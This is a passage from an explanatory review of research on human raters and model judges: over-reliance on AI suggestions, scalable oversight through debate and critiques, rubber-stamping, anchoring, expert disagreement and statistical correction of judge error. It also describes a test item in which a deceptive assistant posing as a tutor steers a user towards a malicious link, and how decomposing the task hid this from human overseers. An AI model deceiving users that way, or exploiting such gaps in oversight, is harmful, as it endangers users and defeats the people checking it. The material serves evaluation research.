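The later round, with practised raters, suggests that experience mattered a great deal. It compared three forms of help with no help, and had about 471 people in each condition. The unaided raters scored 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences, slightly more than the first group scored with evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the labels and confidence scores, were 70.0% accurate, which was worse than unaided raters. When the confidence scores were left out, the drop was not significant. After routing and majority voting, total accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with everything shown. Unaided raters had added 2.6 points to the model's accuracy, and showing raters the model's full output removed more than half of that gain.

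Evidence may help new raters mainly by giving them sources that experienced raters would have found anyway. A team that tested evidence on new raters and then adopted it permanently could end up with ratings that were slower but no more accurate than unaided ones. It would need to repeat the comparison with an unaided group as its raters improved.

### Two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues tried other kinds of help on the items from their varied collection that GPT-5-mini was least confident about. In one condition, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items, this raised individual raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

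About two-thirds of the gain came from the 46 items the model had got right, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 items it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. This would not be over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' definition, because the help did not lower accuracy on the model's mistakes. But raters were poor at telling the model's good answers from its bad ones. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues do call over-reliance.

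The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. A rater facing a long story could look for the passage that supported one of the two candidate answers instead of remembering everything. Raters did worse with suggestions on questions about what people find funny and on some tedious logic puzzles, where they seem to have relied on a wrong suggestion instead of working carefully. They also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

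Showing raters the two candidates helps less when their answers are combined by majority vote. Taking the majority of up to three unaided raters raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%. When raters saw the candidates, voting raised it only from 38.3% to 38.5%, so the gain from showing them fell from 9.9 percentage points to 3.3. People who have read the same two suggestions are more likely to make the same mistake, which a vote can't correct. In Jain and colleagues' repeat of the evidence condition, however, voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. The two studies differ in their tasks and in the number of ratings per item, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that quotations leave raters freer to reach their own conclusions. An evaluator who plans to use majority votes should measure how much the help improves the accuracy of the vote.

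### Breaking the question into parts

In Xu and colleagues' other condition, the model broke each item into about nine subtasks on average and answered them all. It referred any answer in which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, to the rater for help. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. The table compares majority votes on some of the item types with unaided raters' results.

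| Item type | Unaided raters | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Web-search questions | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Graduate science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Possible deception by an assistant | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The web-search questions suit this method because many of them chain together several facts that a rater can look up separately. On the long stories, the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so most of that improvement probably came from the model itself. The science questions required weighing several technical constraints at once, and the model was sometimes confident in all its partial answers but still wrong overall.

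The deception result has a simpler cause. In one conversation, a supposed tutor chatted about gardening while steering the user towards a malicious link. The model turned the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the raters had no chance to report it. On its own, the model had judged 14 of the 17 deception items correctly. The same could happen with the warfarin reply if a model broke it into questions about dose and timing but left out the interaction.

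The problem seems to lie more in the model's instructions than in the idea of subtasks. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour when the issue is deception. With so few items of each type, their results are more useful for learning how the method fails than for estimating how often it does.

### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, revised both methods and tested them on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, biased answers and deception. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. To discourage anchoring, they showed up to three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. They also had the model explain how each subtask related to the purpose of the evaluation. A Claude Sonnet model supplied the candidate answers, and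 a Gemini model supplied the subtasks.

The help barely changed overall accuracy. The majority vote of three raters was right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. Raters did better on items that the models had got right when working alone, but much worse on items that the models had got wrong. Accuracy on the latter fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks.

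This is a problem for an evaluator who wants people to correct a model judge. Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Unaided raters were right on 36.7% of those, so they could have corrected it on 12.7% of all items. Raters who saw the candidate answers were right on only 20.6% of those, so they could have corrected it on about 7.1% of all items. The highest accuracy that perfect routing could reach therefore drops from 78.0% to about 72.4%, and a real router would score lower because it would make some mistakes.

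Showing the candidates in random order didn't stop raters from choosing wrong ones. In one of the deception datasets, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so the wrong answers may have been more persuasive. In one large dataset, on knowledge of different cultures, the subtask method was no longer used as intended. The model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

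These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the change. The help was also worse than it could have been, because on two factual datasets the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. Candidate answers cut accuracy on one of those datasets by 26.3 percentage points, but both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias and fairness. The drop on the models' mistakes is large enough to take seriously. To measure how much of it the help caused, another team would need to assign raters at random and give the helping model its search tool.

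### Conversation, critiques and debate

Interest in these methods grew partly out of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that may be more capable than their supervisors. Researchers proposed debate as a solution in 2018, and in 2022 Saunders and colleagues published work on models that criticise their own outputs. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, also from 2022, reported an experiment with a very simple form of help, in which people chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam questions and questions about long stories under a time limit. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

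Later results were more mixed. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a model that critiques computer code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that lists more of the real faults also tends to report more faults that don't exist. In experiments, debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text of a story, and did little otherwise.

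*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the conversations from the Anthropic experiment and found a less flattering explanation for part of its success. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly sent the model fewer messages than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and people who sent none did best. That would happen if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, because they know different things. But it doesn't protect against the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer.

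Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, in which case length would be weak evidence about strategy. The pattern didn't appear in the story questions, where nobody had time to read the whole text and few could have known the answer, so the gain on those questions needs another explanation.

In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice questions. They answered 69% correctly, compared with 75% for the model alone. A group that also read the model's arguments for both answers got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

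The second experiment gave people more time and better incentives. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. Each person estimated the chance that each answer was right, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

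The list made no significant difference. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who always accepted its answer and did no research would have matched or beaten the average of either group. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the list's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

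More worryingly, people's research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Several participants said they had concluded that the model was right because they found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of the added confidence may have been reasonable, because if a search sometimes exposes a wrong answer, finding nothing is a reason to trust the answer slightly more. Participants did gain more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. Either way, evaluators still end up with raters who are more confident in wrong labels.

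The result applies to simple help on questions that were very hard for the people answering them. Both groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show how people would have done in the same 20 minutes without it. Recchia and colleagues also suggest a useful standard for future work, which is to simply show human judges a leading model's honest best answer. They know of no public test in which any form of oversight with human judges did better than that.

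### When people with help beat the better of the two

These studies disagree partly because they use different standards of success. A model's help can make people more accurate but still leave them less accurate than the model, in which case the evaluator could have used the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations because the tasks varied. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23.

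The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study that had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). The table lists these tasks alongside results from the studies above, starting with the tasks on which people did best relative to the model.

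| Task and help | People alone | Model alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs, suggested labels | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Hard fact-checks, quoted evidence | 67.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| Safety tasks, subtasks | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Safety tasks, three candidate answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Varied hard questions, two candidate answers | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Fake hotel reviews, suggested labels | 55% | 73% | 69% |

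Assistance clearly helped on only two tasks, both of which people already did better than the model. On the other tasks, people with help did about as well as the better of the model alone and people alone, or worse. This is a reason to combine assistance with routing, which can identify the items on which people do better than the model.

Besides being more accurate than the model, raters need help that contains something they lack and can check. Jain and colleagues' practised raters were much more accurate than the model on the hard sentences, but its help either made no difference or made them less accurate. A fact-checker can read a quotation and decide whether it supports a sentence, but a freelancer with no legal training may be unable to tell whether a page about hearsay settles the question, even after 20 minutes.

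Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the results closely match those of their earlier review, which covered almost entirely different studies, so a serious error is less likely.

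The two reviews differ on whether explanations help. The first found no detectable effect, while the second found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained itself. The second finding is not enough to recommend explanations to evaluators, because Jain and colleagues' experiments show that an explanation can raise average accuracy by making good advice more convincing while also making bad advice more convincing.

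The second review also found better results where people and AI did separate parts of a task. This favours having the model gather evidence and the person decide, although the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Raters could also record their own judgment before they see any help, which Shi and colleagues recommend testing. This would at least give the evaluator an independent label. It may do less to protect the rater's final answer, because Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave an initial estimate and still became more confident in GPT-4's mistakes. Most of them knew little about the subjects, though, so they had no strong opinion to defend. A pharmacist who had already marked the warfarin reply as unsafe would probably be harder to persuade that it was safe.

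## How far the human label can be trusted

When a model judge disagrees with a human label, evaluators count the judge as wrong. They also use human labels to set thresholds, compare judges and decide whether a judge can work alone, so faulty labels affect all of these decisions. Some labels are faulty because raters saw a machine's suggestion before choosing, and others because competent raters working alone apply different standards.

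### What suggestions do to labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect of suggestions in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose which of 20 themes each quotation touched on, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends. Five people annotated each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

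One group worked unaided, and three saw themes suggested by GPT-4. Of these three, one saw a plain list, another saw the list with a note that it came from an AI, and the last saw the suggested themes already highlighted on the answer form.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save the annotators time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per quotation, and those with suggestions took 66 to 79, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The aided annotators felt more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they had not stopped reading the quotations.

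Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested themes adopted most of them. Among unaided annotators, 40% of GPT-4's themes had majority support. Among those who saw the suggestions, 81 to 87% did, so the presentation, including the note about AI, made little difference. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them in advance. An evaluator who took agreement between raters as a sign of quality would have thought the labels had improved.

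The models then looked much better. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its list. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found four quotations in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who had GPT-4's list found 19.

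Some of those extra labels may be right, since people overlook things and this task has no answer key. The experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model's, but not that they got worse. Either way, a label that the model influenced is no longer independent evidence for checking that model. The effect could be smaller with experts or on questions with clearer answers, but Schroeder and colleagues didn't test either.

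### Rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's answers without really checking them. Its causes include anchoring and the effort of correcting errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to mark the error. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

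This suggests making approval and rejection equally easy, with one click for each, leaving the correction to someone else, and recruiting some sceptics.

Human reviewers may correct a model's large errors less often than its small ones. *Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which people supervised a program's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. When they did adjust the worst estimates, they also changed them by less. To recognise a large error, a reviewer needs some idea of the right answer, and people who start from the machine's estimate may never form one.

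### Judging before or after the machine

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people resist a machine's mistakes better if they make their own judgment first. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw assessments from a fictitious AI, which was right about two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the last. About half gave their judgment before seeing the AI's, and the rest gave it afterwards.

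In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. The first group then saw the wrong answer too, and could confirm or modify it. At that step only 43.2% of them were right, not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had started from the AI's answer.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's error outright. The published counts imply that another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. An evaluator who measured rubber-stamping by counting accepted errors would have missed most of the wrong answers.

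The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer testimony, and participants rated guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. Where the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer gave an average rating of 18, and people who had already seen it gave 28. Where the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Once everyone had seen the AI's answers, the advantage of judging first disappeared again. Only about 30% of each group was right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

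Withholding the AI's answer may make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw the AI's answer before judging were right in both cases where the AI was right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The larger second experiment found no such significant difference.

Lay people judging defendants are doing a different task from raters judging an assistant, but the practical lesson still applies. Asking raters to judge before seeing the model's label helps only if the evaluator keeps that first judgment. If a rater changes their answer after seeing the label, the software should keep both answers.

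### How the bias reaches the next judge

Dietz warns that errors compound when a team uses rubber-stamped labels to train or calibrate a model judge. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. Reviewers see its labels, correct 40 of the 100 mistakes, approve the other 60, and add no mistakes of their own. The team then treats the reviewed labels as correct and compares three judges against them.

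| | Matches the reviewed labels | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 96% | 90% |
| Revised judge that reproduces the reviewed labels | 100% | 94% |
| Perfect judge | 94% | 100% |

The original judge looks better than it is, and the perfect judge ranks last. If the team also puts reviewed labels into the judge's prompt as examples, it teaches the judge that the 60 approved mistakes are correct. These are probably the most plausible mistakes, since the reviewers approved them. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work that found errors are more systematic when people correct a machine's labels than when they label from scratch. Systematic errors like these don't average out when the team collects more data of the same kind.

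An earlier score can anchor model judges too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a low score, which the researchers had chosen at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. The mention of a revision may account for part of the drop.

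Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested classification on company data with human labels. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, the judge missed 48% of the errors it would otherwise have corrected and changed about 10% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step or to disregard the earlier label did not reduce the total effect on scores. A team that reruns a judge to check old labels should therefore delete those labels from the prompt.

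### Protecting the labels

A team can still benefit from a model's suggestions if annotators see them only after making their own judgments. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label what multilingual text reveals about its speaker, used this order, and an expert then reviewed the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. The model caught some things people had missed, such as an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", that belonged under "vegetarian". But this design misses errors that the annotator and the model share, because the expert reviews only disagreements. The model's label could also sway the expert, though a team could reduce this risk by hiding which label came from the model.

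Labels made with a judge's suggestions overstate its accuracy, so hiding the suggestions altogether is safer when the labels will test that judge. But unaided raters also make mistakes, which tend to make a good judge look worse than it is. Suppose a judge and a rater each get 90% of yes-or-no labels right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on only 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Using several unaided raters per item reduces this problem without anchoring them to the judge's suggestions.

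Teams that can't collect unaided labels for every answer can still collect them for a random sample and keep it for the final check. In the example of the 1,000 answers, accurate unaided labels for a random 200 would reveal about 20 of the judge's mistakes, while the reviewed labels for the same 200 would reveal about eight. A gap that large would show that the reviewers were approving too much.

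The people who label this sample should preferably not have worked with the judge's suggestions before. In earlier work by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people who had classified tissue images with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. In their 2026 paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced this inherited bias, and telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. Even with a warning, people who had the AI's support made more errors than people who had worked without it.

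### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Unaided experts can still disagree, and more care will not necessarily make them agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The factors were severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI.

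The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range only to 0.22–0.56.

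Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. On boundaries, the most lenient gave an average score of 3.82 and the strictest 2.13. The strictest gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that to get a high score, an answer had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

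In interviews, the psychiatrists also described different priorities on the other factors. The most lenient asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. The strictest cared most about whether an answer would suit people from different cultures. The one in between worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never try again.

Raters disagreed especially about answers where a mistake could be fatal. The ratings' mean absolute deviation, a measure of how far apart they were, was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues say disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, although their figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The difference between the suicide and ADHD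 answers is statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a point.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession, and each rated every answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given a different rating the second time. The harm ratings are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats higher harm ratings as meaning more harm. The result for boundaries is much clearer, because the interviews explain it.

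### What an average hides

When the most lenient psychiatrist gave an answer 4 for boundaries, the strictest gave the same answer 2 in 96% of cases. Their average is 3, the same as for an answer that both considered mediocre. The developer would need to improve the mediocre answer, but for the disputed one would need to decide whether an AI must always say what it is.

Averages can also exaggerate progress. Suppose the developer adds one sentence to every answer, reminding users that they are talking to an AI. The strictest psychiatrist's rating might rise from 2 to 5 while the other two ratings stay the same. The average would rise by one point, which looks like a broad improvement even though only one rater scored the answers higher.

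As with model graders, a change of rater can look like a difference between assistants. Across all eight factors, the most lenient psychiatrist gave an average rating of 4.19 and the strictest gave 3.64, so two equally good assistants rated by different psychiatrists could appear to differ by about half a point.

Hiring more experts makes the average score more precise, but it doesn't settle which standard is right. Even with 300 psychiatrists, the score for boundaries would still depend on the proportion of strict to lenient raters.

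### Keeping, separating or settling the disagreement

The simplest alternative is to keep all the ratings. If six of ten pharmacists rate an answer about warfarin safe and four rate it unsafe, the evaluator can record that split instead of the single label "safe". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that forcing one label on such items can change which judge an evaluator selects and what the evaluator concludes about the assistant. If the pharmacists split six to four in favor of "safe" on every answer in a test, a judge that labeled every answer "safe" would score 100% against the majority labels, even though 40% of the ratings were "unsafe".

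Full distributions are hard to act on, and they are only rough when each answer has three raters. Reporting each rater's results separately is often more useful for comparing assistants. If one assistant scores best with every psychiatrist, the developer can choose it without deciding whose standards are right. If the best assistant varies by psychiatrist, the choice depends on whose standards the developer adopts. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, to help explain their ratings. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for the deployed assistant to act more cautiously or for a human to review its answers.

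Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help. They argue that longer training might only make experts conform to the group, and that forcing them to agree would require one of them to give up a defensible view. This is convincing for questions of value, but their own example suggests that a better rubric could remove some of the disagreement. "Boundaries" combined at least two things that raters can check separately: whether the answer says it comes from an AI, and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree about whether each was present. They would still disagree about how many points each deserved, but the team would discuss that once, when writing the rubric, instead of leaving the disagreement hidden in hundreds of ratings.

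Work on a benchmark called VERA-MH supports this view. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Each of three clinicians completed a form with 30 specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined one of four verdicts on each of five aspects of safety. The clinicians' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is zero at the level expected by chance), was 0.77. The psychiatrists' overall alpha had been 0.15. A model judge using the same form reached 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, attributes part of the agreement between judges and clinicians to narrower questions and a set path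 from one question to the next.

The two studies differ in more than their forms. Bentley and colleagues' six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The form also set four of the five verdicts automatically when there was no risk to detect, which can raise agreement. A high alpha means only that the clinicians applied the rules in the same way, and the strictest psychiatrist in the other study might still have rejected those rules.

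It therefore seems worth revising the rubric first and reporting any remaining disagreement separately. A team can test the revised rubric by having experts who took no part in the discussion rate some answers. If they can apply the written rules consistently, the agreement comes from the rubric and not just from raters who have learned to think alike.

### When a judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other

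Expert disagreement also makes it easy to overrate a model judge. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 hours of expert time on 413 business problems set in Europe. Six models answered each problem, and two experts graded each answer. They scored it from 1 to 5 on a rubric, checked it against a list of requirements, and ranked the six answers by preference. DeepSeek V4-Pro then graded the answers in the same way as a model judge.

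The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the preference rankings, tau was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the model judge and an individual expert. Ignoring ties, two experts ordered 67% of pairs the same way, and the judge and an expert about 74%. On the rubric and the checklist, the judge also agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other.

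But its scores were wrong, if the experts' averages are taken as the standard:

| | Rubric: experts | Rubric: judge | Checklist: experts | Checklist: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

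The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts on both measures. But on the rubric it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, so the gap between first and last was 1.82 points, compared with 1.10 in the experts' scores. On the checklist it was too strict with every model, especially the weaker ones. If a company required an average of at least 3 on the rubric, Mistral Large would pass on the experts' scores but fail on the judge's.

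Random variation in the experts' ratings is a more likely cause of the judge's higher correlation than the wider spread of its scores, which is the explanation Arnal and colleagues give. The spread can't be the whole explanation, because spreading scores out doesn't change their order, and tau depends only on order. The correlation between two experts' rubric scores was 0.29. If each expert's score consists of a shared standard plus unrelated error, even a perfect measure of that standard would correlate at only 0.54 (the square root of 0.29) with one expert. A judge that correlated at only 0.54 with that standard would correlate at 0.29 (0.54 × 0.54) with each expert, and so would appear as good as a human.

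Despite the experts' disagreements, the ten strictest and the ten most lenient ranked the models in almost the same order, though the strictest could not clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. The judge would have done about as well as the experts at choosing between these six models, but a team would have to correct the judge's scores against human ones before using them to decide whether any model was good enough. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, so others may spread their scores less widely or distort them differently.

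Testing a judge only on the items where experts agree is more demanding. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, used a judge to classify how models respond when a user challenges them. Its overall kappa with one expert was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between two experts. For whether the model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, the judge's kappa was 0.52 and the experts' was 0.54, so the judge seemed nearly as reliable as they were. But when both experts had put a response in the same category, the judge chose that category only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", so the judge could mostly tell whether a claim had survived, but not whether the model had weakened it.

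## Estimating quality from many model ratings and few human labels

Evaluators often want a single number, such as the share of an assistant's answers that people would accept. Human raters can estimate it from a sample, but a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. A model judge can label every answer, but its mistakes carry over into its average. In several statistical methods, the judge labels every answer, people label a small random sample, and comparing the two sets of labels on that sample shows how much to correct the judge's average.

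### Why the judge's average stays wrong

Suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines, and people would pass 75% of its answers. A model judge passes 96% of the answers that people would pass, but it also passes 40% of those that people would fail. Overall, it passes 82%:

0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.82

Labelling more answers brings the judge's average closer to 82%, not 75%. Going from 2,000 answers to 200,000 shrinks the margin of error around the judge's figure (at the usual 95% level) from about 1.7 percentage points to less than 0.2, so the evaluator becomes more certain of a figure that is 7 points too high.

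*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same judge can overrate one assistant and underrate another. The judge passes some bad answers and fails some good ones, so the balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on how many of the assistant's answers are good. For the judge in this example, they cancel out when 91% of the answers are good. It overrates every assistant below that level and underrates every assistant above it.

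The mistakes also make improvements look smaller. If a new version of the assistant raised the true rate from 75% to 85%, the judge's figure would rise only from 82% to 87.6%.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects any set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. Boyeau (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to evaluating AI models. In its basic form, the estimate is:

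Corrected rate = judge's pass rate on the large set − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate, both on the labelled sample)

The part in brackets is the judge's average error on the human-labeled sample. If that sample is random, the error should be about the same in the large set, so subtracting it removes the bias even if the evaluator doesn't know why the judge makes mistakes.

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 2,000 answers. People and the judge both label another 200, chosen at random:

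| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| People fail | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

On these 200 answers, the judge passes 82% and people pass 75%, so its average error is 7 points. The corrected rate is 82% − 7 points = 75%.

The human labels alone also give 75%, because the judge happened to pass the same share of both sets. If it had passed 84% of the 2,000, the corrected rate would have been 77%, because the human sample would probably have contained slightly too many bad answers by chance. The judge's labels therefore add information even though the judge's own average is wrong.

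Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of this estimate, which determines its margin of error. With their two kinds of judging error added together, it is:

Variance = p(1 − p) / n + (d − (p − θ)²) / m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, θ is people's pass rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, m is the number that people also labelled, and d is the share on which the judge and people disagree. The first term is the sampling variance of the judge's average. The second comes from estimating the judge's error, which is +1 for a wrong pass, −1 for a wrong fail and 0 otherwise. The average squared error is therefore d, and the variance of the errors is d minus the square of the average error.

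In the example, 26 of the 200 labels disagree, so d is 0.13:

0.82 × 0.18 / 2,000 + (0.13 − 0.07²) / 200 ≈ 0.0007

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 2.6 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error, so the corrected result is 75% plus or minus 5.2 points. Without the judge, the variance for the human labels alone is 0.75 × 0.25 / 200, which gives a margin of 6.0 points.

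### Why the gain is small

The 2,000 judge labels improved the estimate about as much as 68 more human labels would have. Almost 90% of the remaining variance comes from the second term, which depends on the 200 answers that people labelled. Even an unlimited number of judge labels would reduce the margin only from 5.2 points to 4.9.

A better judge would help more. If it wrongly passed eight of the 200 answers and wrongly failed two, instead of 20 and six, the margin would fall to 3.6 points. Without a judge, people would have to label about 570 answers to get the same margin.

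Precision is limited by how much the judge's errors vary from answer to answer, not by their average size. If a judge scored every answer exactly half a point too high on a five-point scale, a few human labels would be enough to measure the error and correct it.

The evaluator can also give the judge less influence. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies its contribution by a weight, λ:

Corrected rate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

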